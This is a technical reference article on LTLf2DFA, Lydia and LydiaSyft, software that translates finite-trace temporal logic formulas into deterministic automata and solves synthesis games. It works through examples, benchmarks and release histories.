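# LTLf2DFA, Lydia and related software for temporal logic on finite traces

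## Temporal rules, automata and the LTLf2DFA translator

LTLf2DFA and Lydia are open-source programs that translate rules about the order of events into finite automata. One such rule is "Whenever a request arrives, a reply goes out at the next step." The automaton for a rule is an abstract machine that reads a record of events one step at a time, accepts the record if it obeys the rule, and rejects it otherwise. Both programs come from Giuseppe De Giacomo's research group at Sapienza University of Rome.

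Francesco Fuggitti wrote LTLf2DFA in 2018, during a master's thesis that De Giacomo supervised. *FOND Planning for LTLf and PLTLf Goals* (Fuggitti, 2020), an extract from that thesis, used it to give automated planners goals about the whole course of a plan, where ordinary planning goals describe only the final state. *Compositional Approach to Translate LTLf/LDLf into Deterministic Finite Automata* (De Giacomo and Favorito, 2021) presented Lydia, the newer program, as a translator that assembles the automaton from the parts of the rule and covers a richer language of rules. According to a companion demonstration paper by Favorito and De Giacomo, Lydia can be used from the command line, as a C++ library, over the web and from Python. LTLf2DFA is simpler because it relies on MONA, a program from the 1990s, for the hard part of the translation.

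### Traces and the languages for rules

A trace is a finite sequence of steps, where each step is the set of basic statements (propositions) that are true at that moment. Let a stand for "a request arrives" and b for "a reply goes out". Positions start at 0, so the trace {a}, {b}, {} has a request at position 0, a reply at position 1, and neither at position 2.

Amir Pnueli's linear temporal logic (LTL) of 1977 describes infinite runs of this kind. In 2013 De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi proposed LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, which keeps the syntax and changes the meaning to suit processes that end. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators for time. In the notation of Zhu, Pu and Vardi (2019), in *First-Order vs. Second-Order Encodings for LTLf-to-Automata Translation*, the main ones are:

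- X φ (next): a next step exists, and φ holds there.
- N φ (weak next): the current step is the last one, or φ holds at the next.
- φ U ψ (until): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one, starting from now.
- F φ (eventually): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ (always): φ holds at every step from now to the last.

A formula holds on a trace when it holds at position 0. The two versions of "next" differ only on finite traces. On an infinite trace every step has a successor, so "not next not φ" and "next φ" are equivalent. On a finite trace they differ at the last step, where X φ is false and N φ is true, whatever φ is. In lecture slides for a Sapienza course, Patrizi expresses the weak version as a conditional: "if next step exists then at next step ϕ holds".

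LTLf has the expressive power of first-order logic over finite traces, which is less than that of regular expressions. For example, no LTLf formula describes exactly the traces with an even number of steps. Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which Lydia accepts but LTLf2DFA does not, removes this limit by allowing regular expressions inside formulas. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ holds at a step if some stretch of the trace starting there matches the regular expression ρ and φ holds where the stretch ends; [ρ]φ holds if φ holds at the end of every matching stretch. The expressions allow sequence (;), choice (+), repetition (*) and a test (ψ?), which checks the formula ψ without moving forward. If "end" abbreviates "no step remains", then ⟨(true; true)*⟩end describes the traces of even length.

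Formulas in pure-past linear temporal logic (PPLTL) are evaluated at the last step of the trace and refer only to that step and earlier ones. Y φ (yesterday) means that a previous step exists and φ held there, O φ (once) that φ holds now or held earlier, H φ (historically) that φ has held at every step so far, and φ S ψ (since) that ψ held at some point and φ has held ever since. Fuggitti gives the example of a driving goal in which the car is at location 13 and has passed through location 23, which as a past formula is "at 13, and once at 23". Older pages about LTLf2DFA call the same language PLTLf.

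### Deterministic automata and their size

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of an alphabet Σ, a finite set of states Q, an initial state q₀, a transition function δ from Q × Σ to Q, and a set F of accepting states. For temporal rules, each letter of the alphabet represents one step of a trace and specifies which propositions are true and which are false. The automaton starts in q₀, moves to the state given by δ for each step it reads, and accepts the trace if it finishes in a state in F. Because δ is a function, there is exactly one next state at each step.

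DFAs are useful because the current state records everything about the past that can still affect whether a trace is accepted. If two histories lead to the same state, any continuation has the same result after either. A monitor therefore needs to store only the current state, however long the trace, and a planner or learning agent can treat that state as one more fact about its present situation. Each rule also has only one minimal DFA, apart from the names of the states, so translating two formulas and comparing their minimal DFAs shows whether they are equivalent.

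De Giacomo and Favorito give the worst case as doubly exponential in the length of the formula, for both the translation time and the size of the resulting DFA. A bound of the form 2^(2^n) passes four billion at n = 5. The two exponentials come from two steps in the textbook translation, which first turns the formula into an alternating automaton. This automaton has roughly one state per subformula and may pursue several branches that must all succeed. Converting it to an ordinary nondeterministic automaton means tracking sets of those states, and making the result deterministic means tracking sets of sets.

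De Giacomo and Favorito report that in practice the DFA is usually manageable. They connect this with earlier observations by others that determinising automata on finite strings seldom produces the explosion in size that theory permits. *DAG-Based Compositional Approaches for LTLf to DFA Conversions* (2024) also restates the doubly exponential worst case but notes that tools such as Lydia often succeed on large formulas. Neither observation guarantees that the DFA for a particular formula will be manageable.

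Translating past formulas has a better bound, which both Fuggitti and Zhu et al. put at a single exponential. Whether "φ since ψ" holds now depends on φ and ψ at the current step and on whether "φ since ψ" held one step ago, so the automaton only has to remember one true/false value for each such subformula. With k such values, it has at most 2^k states. In a later doctoral thesis, Fuggitti (2023) used the same property to develop more efficient planning methods.

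### How LTLf2DFA translates a formula

The README of WhiteMech's *LTLf2DFA* (WhiteMech is the name under which the Sapienza group publishes its code) describes a tool that takes an LTLf or PPLTL formula and returns a minimal DFA. From Python, the whole job takes three lines:

```python
from ltlf2dfa.parser.ltlf import LTLfParser
formula = LTLfParser()("G(a -> X b)")
print(formula.to_dfa())
```

The second line parses the text into a tree, here with G at the root, the implication below it, and a and X b below that. The call to `to_dfa()` then rewrites the tree in first-order logic, passes the result to MONA, and returns MONA's automaton in DOT, a plain-text format that graph-drawing software can display. On the command line, the user specifies the language with `-l ltlf` or `-l ppltl` and gives the path of a file containing the formula.

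The rewriting is possible because first-order logic over the positions of a finite string can express exactly what LTLf can. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) had already used this route to get from LTLf to MONA. Zhu and colleagues set out the rules, which follow the definitions of the operators almost word for word. Each proposition p becomes a predicate Q_p, where Q_p(x) means that p is true at position x. "Next φ" at x becomes "there is a position y with y = x + 1, and φ holds at y". Weak next adds the alternative "x = last". "φ until ψ" at x becomes

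∃y (x ≤ y ≤ last ∧ ψ at y ∧ ∀z (x ≤ z < y → φ at z)).

The same scheme applies to past operators, with y = x − 1 in place of y = x + 1 and evaluation starting from the last position.

MONA, from Aarhus University, then works through the first-order formula from the inside out. It treats a variable such as y as an extra track alongside the propositions, with a mark at one position, and has ready-made automata for conditions such as y = z + 1. It handles "and" by taking the product of two automata, "not" by swapping accepting and rejecting states, and "there is a y" by erasing the y track. Erasing a track can leave several transitions for the same letter, so MONA makes the automaton deterministic again and minimises it before going on. In general, each determinisation can make the automaton exponentially larger, and there is no fixed limit on how many times this can happen. De Giacomo and Favorito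 add that this growth, too, does not show in practice.

Much of MONA's speed comes from how it stores transitions. It lists states explicitly but represents transitions as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), compact graphs of true/false tests that skip any proposition that does not affect the outcome. A table with an entry for every letter would be impractical, since 20 propositions give over a million possible letters.

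The intermediate language could also have been monadic second-order logic, which MONA accepts and which can quantify over sets of positions. An encoding in that logic introduces one set for each subformula, containing the positions where the subformula holds, and then needs only a single "for all positions" to relate the sets. This simpler arrangement of quantifiers might have made the formulas easier for MONA to process. Zhu and colleagues built two encodings of this kind, tried several optimisations of each, and compared them with the first-order encoding. The first-order encoding performed better than both, which supports the choice Fuggitti had made for LTLf2DFA.

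Python's package manager installs LTLf2DFA but not MONA, which the user has to install separately. LTLf2DFA also doesn't accept formulas that mix future and past operators. For example, the most natural way to write "every reply has a request at or before it" is G(b → O a), which mixes the future operator G with the past operator O. The same rule can be written in PPLTL as H(b → O a), because H ("historically") covers the whole trace when evaluated at the last step. Other mixed formulas are harder to rewrite.

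### The automaton for G(a → X b)

The README's own example, G(a → X b), is the request-and-reply rule from the start of this section: at every step, if a holds, then a next step exists and b holds there. By the first-order rules it becomes

∀z (0 ≤ z ≤ last → (¬Q_a(z) ∨ ∃y (y = z + 1 ∧ Q_b(y)))).

At every position z, either a is false or z has a successor y where b is true. To check this from left to right, an automaton needs to track only whether a was true at the previous position and whether the rule has already been broken. It therefore has three states, "nothing due", "b due" and "failed". It starts in "nothing due", which is also the only accepting state.

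| Current state | neither a nor b | a only | b only | both a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing due | nothing due | b due | nothing due | b due |
| b due | failed | failed | nothing due | b due |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

In "nothing due", the value of b doesn't matter, because the rule allows b without a preceding a. In "b due", a step without b leads to "failed". If b occurs in the same step as a new a, it meets the existing obligation and the new a creates another, so the state stays the same. No two of the three states can be merged, because "nothing due" is the only accepting state, and one further step {b} leads to acceptance from "b due" but not from "failed".

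On the trace {a}, {a, b}, {b}, the automaton moves from "nothing due" to "b due", stays there at the second step, returns to "nothing due" at the third, and accepts. On {a}, {b}, {a}, it moves to "b due", back to "nothing due", and to "b due" again, where the trace ends and the automaton rejects it. Under this formula, a request at the final step always breaks the rule because there is no next step in which a reply could come.

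MONA's text output writes such transitions with one character per proposition: 1 for true, 0 for false and X for either. With a first and b second, the state "nothing due" has the lines 0X (stay) and 1X (go to "b due"). The documentation of another WhiteMech tool shows a similar automaton with two states for the propositions "request" and "response". A request without a response leads to the second state, and any later response leads back. There is no "failed" state because the response has no deadline. The one-step deadline in G(a → X b) makes irreparable failure possible.

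Replacing X with the weak next gives G(a → N b), and the first-order formula gains the alternative "z = last". All twelve transitions stay the same, but "b due" becomes an accepting state. The automaton now accepts {a}, {b}, {a}, because a request at the last step no longer needs a reply. A trace such as {a}, {} fails under both versions. The right version depends on what the end of a trace means in the application. The weak version is fairer if recording merely stopped, while the strong version is fairer if the process is over and the customer never got a reply.

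Definitions differ on whether a formula has a truth value on the empty trace, which has no steps. Zhu and colleagues define truth only at positions that exist, so a formula has no truth value on a trace without a position 0. De Giacomo and Favorito depart from the 2013 definition of LTLf by allowing the empty trace. Under their definition, G(a → X b) is true on the empty trace because no step violates the condition, and F b is false because no step contains b. The automaton in the table also accepts the empty trace, because its start state is accepting. To reject the empty trace, it would need a fourth state, a rejecting start state with the same outgoing transitions as "nothing due".

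Neither the README nor Fuggitti's *LTLf2DFA* documentation page specifies whether X is strong or weak, or how the tool treats the empty trace. Users can determine both from the printed automaton. For G(a → X b), the next operator is strong if the single step {a} leads to a rejecting state, and the empty trace passes if the initial state is accepting. The first check is worth making before moving formulas between tools, because X doesn't have the same meaning in all of them. In the documentation of Spot, a widely used automata library, plain X is the weak next. Spot (2025) also introduced an unrelated program named ltlf2dfa.

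### Releases and maintenance

The *ltlf2dfa* record on Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source projects, dates the repository to 13 April 2018. The release history in WhiteMech's *LTLf2DFA* (2022) begins with version 0.1.0 on 18 July 2018. Version 1.0.0, in May 2020, was the largest overhaul of the early years, with a new parser, reworked grammars, documentation and the first tests. Version 1.0.1 added the option of getting the automaton in MONA's format instead of DOT. Version 1.0.2, of 25 February 2022, added "weak before", the past counterpart of weak next. It also corrected an error in the translation of "once", so anyone who used "once" in an earlier release has reason to run the translation again.

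Some dates in this history are unreliable. It lists version 0.2.2 under September 2019, but the *ltlf2dfa* page on piwheels, a service that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, lists it under September 2018. The earlier year must be right, because the archive record for *LTLf2DFA* (2019), published in March 2019, already links to a follow-up of that version. The two lists also differ by almost a year on version 1.0.1, with one giving July 2020 and the other June 2021.

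Development then slowed. When Ecosyste.ms last synchronised its record, in August 2025, the most recent code change dated from 20 March 2024 and 12 issues were open. The Python Package Index now has a new major version, WhiteMech's *LTLf2DFA* 2.0.0. The index page shows no upload date, but this version comes with different development tools from those in the older README, so it probably postdates the August 2025 record. Work on the code now requires Python 3.11 or later, whereas Fuggitti's *ltlf2dfa* package file for 1.0.2 specified 3.8.1 and classed the software as "Alpha". Little has changed for users. The commands, accepted languages and GNU Lesser General Public License are the same, and MONA must still be installed. The installable file is about 31 kilobytes, which reflects how much of the translation happens in MONA.

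## How Lydia builds an automaton from the parts of a formula

Lydia works on the temporal formula itself, whereas LTLf2DFA translates the whole formula into first-order logic and passes it to MONA, which builds the DFA. Lydia builds a small DFA for each innermost part of the formula and combines these DFAs as the surrounding operators require, until it has one DFA for the whole formula. De Giacomo and Favorito contrast this bottom-up order with the usual top-down methods, which begin at the outermost operator and compute, state by state, what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Every intermediate result in the bottom-up order is a complete DFA, so Lydia can minimise it before the next step.

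### A rule for each construct

Lydia's rules cover only LDLf, so an LTLf formula has to go through a translation first. Favorito and Zhu (2023), in *LydiaSyft*, note that the LDLf version is only linearly longer. A proposition p becomes ⟨p⟩tt, where tt is a formula that is true at every point, including the point after the last step. Its opposite, ff, is false everywhere. "Not" and "and" stay as they are. If φ′ stands for the translation of φ, the temporal operators become:

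- X φ: ⟨true⟩(φ′ ∧ ¬end)
- φ U ψ: ⟨(φ′?; true)*⟩(ψ′ ∧ ¬end)

Here "true" is a regular expression that matches any single step. The formula for "until" checks φ and moves forward one step, as many times as necessary, then requires ψ. The condition ¬end keeps the evaluation inside the trace. Without it, X ¬b would hold on a one-step trace, because b is not true at the point after the last step.

Lydia then applies one rule per construct, starting from the innermost:

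| LDLf formula | DFA |
|---|---|
| tt | one accepting state that loops on every letter |
| ff | one rejecting state that loops on every letter |
| φ ∧ ψ, φ ∨ ψ | the product of the two DFAs, accepting where both accept (∧) or at least one does (∨) |
| ¬φ | the DFA for φ with accepting and rejecting states swapped |
| ⟨p⟩φ, for a propositional p | a new rejecting start state; p leads to the start of the DFA for φ, anything else to a permanent rejecting state |
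| ⟨ψ?⟩φ | the DFA for ψ ∧ φ |
| ⟨ρ₁; ρ₂⟩φ | the DFA for ⟨ρ₁⟩⟨ρ₂⟩φ |
| ⟨ρ₁ + ρ₂⟩φ | the DFA for ⟨ρ₁⟩φ ∨ ⟨ρ₂⟩φ |
| ⟨ρ*⟩φ | closure and concatenation, or an alternating automaton |

Formulas with square brackets need little extra, because [ρ]φ is equivalent to ¬⟨ρ⟩¬φ.

*Compositional LDLf-to-DFA* (Favorito, 2021) works through ⟨a + b⟩⟨c; d⟩tt, which requires a or b, then c, then d. The rules for choice and sequence rewrite it as ⟨a⟩⟨c⟩⟨d⟩tt ∨ ⟨b⟩⟨c⟩⟨d⟩tt. For the left half, Lydia starts from the one-state DFA for tt and puts a new start state in front of it for d, then one for c, then one for a. It builds the right half the same way, with b in place of a. The product of the two DFAs minimises to a chain of four states, plus a rejecting state for traces that leave the chain.

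### Repetition and the extra bit

The star is the only construct that introduces nondeterminism. If ρ contains no tests, Lydia builds a DFA for ρ and takes its Kleene closure, which accepts any number of matches in a row, including none. Lydia then concatenates the result with the DFA for φ, so the final automaton accepts a trace if ρ* matches some prefix of it and φ holds on the rest.

Closure and concatenation both add transitions. In the closure, an accepting state must also behave like the start state, because another match may begin there. In the concatenation, an accepting state of the left automaton must also behave like the start state of the right one. Such a state can have two successors for the same letter, and MONA's library cannot store such an automaton.

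Lydia solves this by adding an artificial proposition, e, to the alphabet. The old transitions out of the affected states require e to be true and the new ones require it to be false, so the automaton stays deterministic. Lydia then removes e with existential projection, the library operation MONA uses for "there is a y". Each state of the resulting automaton is a set of old states, and it accepts if at least one of them accepts. Favorito credits the technique to Fang Yu and colleagues, who published it in 2008 in work on verifying programs that process strings.

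The same slides illustrate the closure with the two strings 0 and 001. After one 0, a further 0 may be the second symbol of 001 or a new match of 0 by itself. With one value of e the automaton continues with 001, and with the other it starts a new match. Erasing e and making the automaton deterministic gives four states, which minimisation reduces to three.

### Working out a U b by hand

The rule for "until" turns a U b into ⟨(⟨a⟩tt?; true)*⟩(⟨b⟩tt ∧ ¬end). The test ⟨a⟩tt? checks only the step that "true" then consumes. Together they match exactly one step in which a is true, so the starred expression is equivalent to a*. The condition ¬end is redundant because ⟨b⟩tt already requires a step. The formula therefore simplifies to ⟨a*⟩⟨b⟩tt.

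The DFA for a* has an accepting state, "waiting", that loops while a is true and otherwise leads to "failed". The DFA for ⟨b⟩tt moves from its start state to "satisfied" if b is true and to "failed" if b is false. "Satisfied" is an accepting state that loops on every letter. Concatenation gives "waiting" the outgoing transitions of both automata and makes it a rejecting state, since a trace that ends there has not yet satisfied ⟨b⟩tt.

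| Letter read in "waiting" | e true: continue a* | e false: go on to b | After erasing e |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither a nor b | failed | failed | {failed} |
| a only | waiting | failed | {waiting, failed} |
| b only | failed | satisfied | {satisfied, failed} |
| both a and b | waiting | satisfied | {waiting, satisfied} |

The extra bit e matters most in the bottom row. A step with both a and b can continue the run of a's or supply the b that ends it, so without e the same letter would lead from "waiting" to two different states. Adding e splits that letter into two, each with one successor. Erasing e then combines the two successors into the set {waiting, satisfied}, which is accepting because "satisfied" is accepting.

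Following every letter from every set produces six sets. Three of them contain "satisfied" and accept now and after any continuation, so minimisation merges them into one state. The sets {waiting} and {waiting, failed} also merge, because no continuation from "failed" leads to acceptance. This leaves a DFA with three states. From "waiting", any step with b leads to "satisfied", a step with only a stays in "waiting", and a step with neither leads to "failed". The DFA never leaves either of the other two states once it reaches them.

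### Tests that look ahead

A test inside a star can also depend on more of the trace than one repetition covers. Favorito gives the example ⟨(⟨a; a⟩tt?; true)*⟩⟨b⟩tt, where each repetition advances one step but the test needs two. The formula requires that b holds at some step and that, at every earlier step, a holds both there and at the next step. If Lydia split the trace into one-step matches here, it would truncate the test and change the formula's meaning. Whenever Lydia cannot rule out such a test, it uses an alternating automaton instead, as in the textbook translation.

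Even then Lydia keeps part of the work compositional. It builds DFAs in advance for each test and for the formula after the star, and links the alternating automaton to them. In the example, the automaton can proceed from the start either by following the DFA for ⟨b⟩tt, or by following the DFA for ⟨a; a⟩tt and also returning to the start after one step. An existential bit chooses between these alternatives, and a universal bit chooses between the two branches of the second alternative, which must both succeed. Lydia first erases the universal bit, using a projection under which a set of states accepts only if all its members accept, and then erases the existential bit. The minimal DFA has four states. A b at the first step is enough, but once a step has passed without b, every later step up to and including the one with b must also contain a.

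Lydia moves the alternation into the alphabet because, with MONA's way of storing automata, an extra transition is cheaper than an extra state.

### Storage and heuristics

Favorito and De Giacomo (2021) stress in *Lydia* that the tool uses only MONA's automata library and none of its machinery for logic. In this library, each state points to the root of a decision diagram whose leaves are the possible next states. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* describes finding the next state by following the "high" branch at each true proposition and the "low" branch at each false one until reaching a leaf. In the a U b automaton, the diagram for "waiting" can test b first. If b is true, the high branch leads to "satisfied". If b is false, the low branch leads to a test of a, which ends at "waiting" if a is true and "failed" if a is false. States share any identical parts of their diagrams. De Giacomo and Favorito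 added Kleene closure, concatenation and universal projection to the library. According to its README, WhiteMech's *Lydia* also requires a build of MONA with changed limits on the number of variables and the size of the BDD tables.

Lydia minimises the DFA after every step. Minimising a DFA with n explicit states takes time proportional to n log n. De Giacomo and Favorito observe that the minimal DFA is often about as large as the nondeterministic automaton it came from, although it could be exponentially larger. If a conjunction or disjunction has more than two parts, Lydia combines the two smallest DFAs first, puts the result back in the queue, and repeats. It takes this heuristic from Lisa, a translator that Bansal, Li and colleagues introduced in *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019). They reason that a tool that fails on the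 two smallest automata would probably fail on any other pair too.

### Worst-case cost

Most of the rules require little computation. Adding a start state takes constant time, and products are polynomial. Stars require much more, because closure and concatenation can each make an automaton exponentially larger when Lydia erases e, and the detour through an alternating automaton adds two exponentials. When one star contains another, the outer exponential applies to the result of the inner one. Formulas can nest stars to any depth, so no fixed number of exponentials bounds the total. De Giacomo and Favorito therefore call the method nonelementary, the term for running times without such a bound, and note that MONA is too.

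The finished DFA is within the doubly exponential limit, because the textbook translation yields a DFA of that size and Lydia's minimised result cannot be larger. The same limit holds for the minimised DFA of each part. The nonelementary estimate combines the worst case of every step as if nothing shrank in between, so it is a poor guide to where a real run has difficulty. Difficulty tends to arise within a single step, after Lydia has made an automaton deterministic and before it has minimised it.

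### Lisa and the 2021 evaluation

When Lydia appeared, Lisa was the obvious tool to compare it with. Lisa splits a formula only at its outermost "and", which suits specifications that are long lists of requirements, and uses existing tools to make a minimal DFA for each requirement. It then combines these DFAs, smallest first, and minimises the results while they are small. Once the smaller of the next two DFAs has more than 800 states, or the product of their sizes passes a second threshold, Lisa switches all remaining DFAs to a symbolic form that encodes the states themselves in bits. Bansal and colleagues set the second threshold by experiment, at 300,000 for formulas about the game Nim and 2,500 for all others.

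After the switch, Lisa stops minimising, so the final DFA may not be minimal. Minimisation typically reduced the number of states by a factor of two or three, which matters for an explicit list but saves only one or two bits in symbolic form. In a test of 454 formulas, with one hour and 8 GB of memory allowed for each, Lisa finished 372, a version that never switched finished 338, and the MONA-based route finished 307.

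De Giacomo and Favorito used formulas from the same families in 2021: 400 random conjunctions, 20 single counters, 10 double counters and 24 Nim games. They ran the tools on a laptop with a 1.9 GHz Core i7 processor and 16 GB of memory, and stopped any run that reached 300 seconds. The following table gives some of their times, in seconds, for building the DFA in the Nim family. The two numbers after each name set the size of the game, and a dash means the tool ran out of time or memory.

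| Formula | Lydia | MONA-based route | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| nim 1 1 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| nim 1 2 | 0.02 | – | 0.16 |
| nim 1 8 | 0.82 | – | 1.83 |
| nim 2 5 | 34.86 | – | 108.86 |
| nim 2 6 | 114.87 | – | – |
| nim 4 1 | 8.97 | – | 109.79 |
| nim 5 1 | 243.62 | – | – |
| nim 5 2 | – | – | – |

Lydia finished 19 of the 24 Nim formulas, Lisa 16 and the MONA-based route one. Lydia and the MONA-based route use the same automata library, so the gap comes mainly from how they build the automaton. Minimisation also helped. A version of Lisa that worked symbolically from the start, and so never minimised the combined automata, took 267 seconds on "nim 1 4", while the normal version took 0.13 seconds and Lydia 0.09.

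On the largest counters, however, Lydia ran out of memory, while Lisa built the DFA. De Giacomo and Favorito point to Lisa's ability to switch representations and its use of Spot instead of MONA's library for products. The version of Lisa that never switches also finished these counters, so switching cannot be the whole explanation.

*DAG-Based Compositional Approaches for LTLf to DFA Conversions* later compared the tools again, with four hours and 16 GB per formula and a different set of Nim games. This time Lisa was faster on all 15 Nim formulas that both tools finished, but Lydia finished 24 Nim formulas in total. On the single counters, Lydia reached size 14 and Lisa reached size 10. Which tool does better evidently depends a good deal on the formulas and the time limit.

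The 2024 paper mainly presented a successor, Lisa2, which splits formulas at "and" and "or" but leaves temporal subformulas whole. Combining DFAs then takes only polynomial operations, whereas Lydia may have to project and determinise at each temporal operator. Lisa2 also builds the DFA for a repeated subformula only once, which De Giacomo and Favorito had listed as future work for Lydia. When both tools used MONA's data structure, Lisa2 took 2.5 seconds on a Nim formula that took Lydia almost two hours. The times were much closer on the counter of size 14, where subformulas do not repeat, with Lisa2 taking about 2 hours 34 minutes and Lydia about 2 hours 47 minutes.

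*Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) still called Lydia the best-performing translator overall, and *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) used its successor LydiaSyft to build DFAs. By May 2026, *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) was using Spot as the state of the art. Spot's newer method, described in *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), returns to the top-down order. It labels each state with the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy, and computes the decision diagram for all successors at once. For a U b, the diagram leads to "true" if b holds, back to a U b if only a holds, and to "false" otherwise. These are the same three states as before, reached without concatenation or projection.

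### Errors in the released code

De Giacomo and Favorito prove by induction over the constructs of LDLf that the DFA for a formula accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. The proof covers the algorithm, but the program can still contain mistakes. According to the release notes in WhiteMech's *Releases*, version 0.1.2 corrected a mistake in the concatenation of two DFAs that had made the result wrong for some formulas, such as a U (b U c). This formula describes a run of a's, then a run of b's, then a c, where either run may be empty. A correct DFA accepts the trace {a}, {b}, {c} and rejects {b}, {a}, {c}.

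The 2021 demonstration paper gives 0.1.1 as the current version, so the published evaluation predates the correction. It is unclear from the notes which earlier versions had the error or whether it affected any benchmark formula. Version 0.1.3 corrected a further mistake, in the translation of "release" from LTLf to LDLf. The formula φ R ψ, defined as ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ), requires ψ at every step up to and including the first one where φ holds, or to the end of the trace if φ never does. Anyone with automata from older versions can check them against LTLf2DFA, which uses the same automata library but a separate translation. The two minimal DFAs should match if both tools treat the empty trace the same way. Lydia's `--no-empty` option excludes it.

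## From automaton to strategy: LydiaSyft and its competitors

A DFA is enough to check a finished trace, but a controller has to act while the trace is still growing. LTLf synthesis therefore divides the propositions between two players, the agent (the controller) and the environment, which stands for everything outside the agent's control. Each player sets its own propositions at each step. A strategy is a function from the environment's moves so far to the agent's next move. The task is to compute a strategy that produces a trace satisfying the formula whatever the environment does.

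LydiaSyft, by Favorito, Shufang Zhu and colleagues, combines Lydia with Syft, the game solver that *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* introduced in 2017. Lydia can also perform synthesis by itself, as Favorito and De Giacomo note, so both programs appear in comparisons of solvers.

### Synthesis as a game

The states of the DFA are the positions of the game. In each round, both players set their propositions, and the DFA reads the combined assignment as one letter and moves to the next state. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) defines the agent as the winner as soon as the play reaches an accepting state, and the environment as the winner if the play goes on forever without reaching one. The agent therefore only needs to reach one moment at which the trace so far satisfies the whole formula, and the trace ends there.

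The order of moves within a round can change the result. A Moore controller moves before it sees the environment's current move, and a Mealy controller moves afterward. Suppose the environment sets a, the agent sets b, and the formula is G(a ↔ b). A Mealy controller can copy a and win in one step, whereas a Moore controller loses if the environment always picks the opposite value.

A state is winning if the agent has a winning strategy from it, and the formula is realizable exactly when the initial state is winning. Solving the game takes time proportional to its size, so building the DFA is the slow step.

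### How LydiaSyft solves the game

LydiaSyft first tries to avoid building the DFA. Favorito and Zhu use Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical constraints, for two quick checks on the formula. Duret-Lutz and colleagues set out the rules behind these checks:

- To test whether the agent can win in one step, treat the first step as the last. Strong next becomes false, weak next becomes true, G φ and F φ become φ, and φ U ψ becomes ψ. If the agent can satisfy the resulting Boolean formula, the original is realizable.
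- To test whether the agent has no chance, push negations down to the propositions, replace both versions of next with true, and replace φ U ψ with φ ∨ ψ. G φ again becomes φ, but F φ becomes true, because φ may still hold at a later step. If the agent cannot satisfy even this weaker formula, the original is unrealizable.

If neither check gives an answer, Lydia builds the DFA and LydiaSyft converts it to a fully symbolic form. LydiaSyft numbers the states in binary, which takes ⌈log₂|S|⌉ new propositions for a set S of states, so ten bits are enough for 1,000 states. A function η(X, Y, Z) computes the bits of the next state from the environment's propositions X, the agent's propositions Y and the current state's bits Z. A formula f(Z) is true for the accepting states. LydiaSyft stores both as BDDs, so one operation can act on a large set of states.

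The solver then works backwards from the accepting states. It keeps a formula w for the winning states found so far and a formula t for pairs of a winning state and an output that wins from it. Both start as f, because the game is over in an accepting state and the output no longer matters. Each round computes

tᵢ₊₁(Z, Y) = tᵢ(Z, Y) ∨ (¬wᵢ(Z) ∧ ∀X. wᵢ(η(X, Y, Z)))

wᵢ₊₁(Z) = ∃Y. tᵢ₊₁(Z, Y).

The first line adds a state and an output if the state is not yet known to be winning and the output leads to a known winning state for every input. The second line drops the output and keeps the state. "For all X" comes after the choice of Y, so these formulas describe a Moore controller. The computation stops when w no longer changes, which takes at most |S| rounds because every earlier round adds at least one state. If w is true for the initial state, a procedure called Boolean synthesis extracts from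 t a function that gives one winning output for each winning state.

### Two formulas by hand

LydiaSyft's documentation uses the example F(a ∨ b), with a as the input and b as the output. The one-step check is enough to show that it is realizable, since the formula becomes a ∨ b and the agent can set b to true, but the example is still convenient for following the fixpoint computation. The DFA has two states, "waiting" and "satisfied", so it can be encoded with one bit z, which is false in "waiting" and true in "satisfied". The next value of z is z ∨ a ∨ b, and the accepting formula is z.

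Both w₀ and t₀ are therefore z. In the first round, ∀a (z ∨ a ∨ b) simplifies to z ∨ b, because the disjunction has to hold even when a is false. This gives t₁ = z ∨ b and w₁ = ∃b (z ∨ b), which is true for both states. The next round changes nothing. The initial state is winning, and the strategy read from t₁ is to set b to true.

The same example shows why the formula for t contains ¬wᵢ(Z). Without it, the second round would accept any output in "waiting", because every move from there leads to a state marked as winning in w₁. The extracted strategy could then keep b false forever, and if the environment also kept a false, the play would never leave "waiting". Because ¬wᵢ(Z) requires the state to be new, each move brings the agent closer to an accepting state.

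For G(a → X b), with a strong next and over nonempty traces, neither one-step check is conclusive, so LydiaSyft has to build the DFA. The DFA has the three states from the earlier table, "nothing due", "b due" and "failed", plus a rejecting start state with the same outgoing transitions as "nothing due". Two bits encode the four states. Only "nothing due" accepts, so w₀ contains only that state.

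A state can be added to this set if some value of b leads from it to "nothing due" for both values of a. If a is true, the start state leads to "b due" whatever b is. From "b due", a true a leads back to "b due" if the agent sets b to true and to "failed" otherwise, and "failed" has no way out. The first round therefore adds no states, and the start state is not winning. An environment that keeps a true creates a new obligation at every step, so the agent can never stop with all of them met.

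Two small changes in the definitions reverse this answer:

- If the empty trace counts, the initial state is "nothing due" itself, which is accepting. The agent wins before the first move.
- With the weak next, "b due" is accepting too. Every first step leads from the start state to an accepting state, so the agent wins after one step whatever it does.

LTLf synthesis conventions vary. *Forward LTLf Synthesis* (Favorito, 2023) allows the empty trace, while Duret-Lutz and colleagues exclude it. In Spot's *ltlfsynt*, plain X is the weak next, so `G(a -> X b)` is realizable, while `G(a -> X[!] b)`, which uses the strong next, is not. According to its documentation, other tools may also default to a different order of moves.

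The two "realizable" answers have little practical use, because the agent wins by stopping before the rule requires anything. To constrain the agent for longer, a specification needs a goal that takes time to achieve, such as "eventually the parcel is delivered".

### Assumptions about the environment

LydiaSyft has five modes. Besides ordinary synthesis, Favorito and Zhu provide:

- `maxset`, which computes maximally permissive strategies. These leave the agent as much choice among winning moves as possible, where an ordinary strategy fixes one move per state.
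- `fairness`, which assumes that some condition on the environment holds again and again.
- `stability`, which assumes that the condition holds permanently from some point on.
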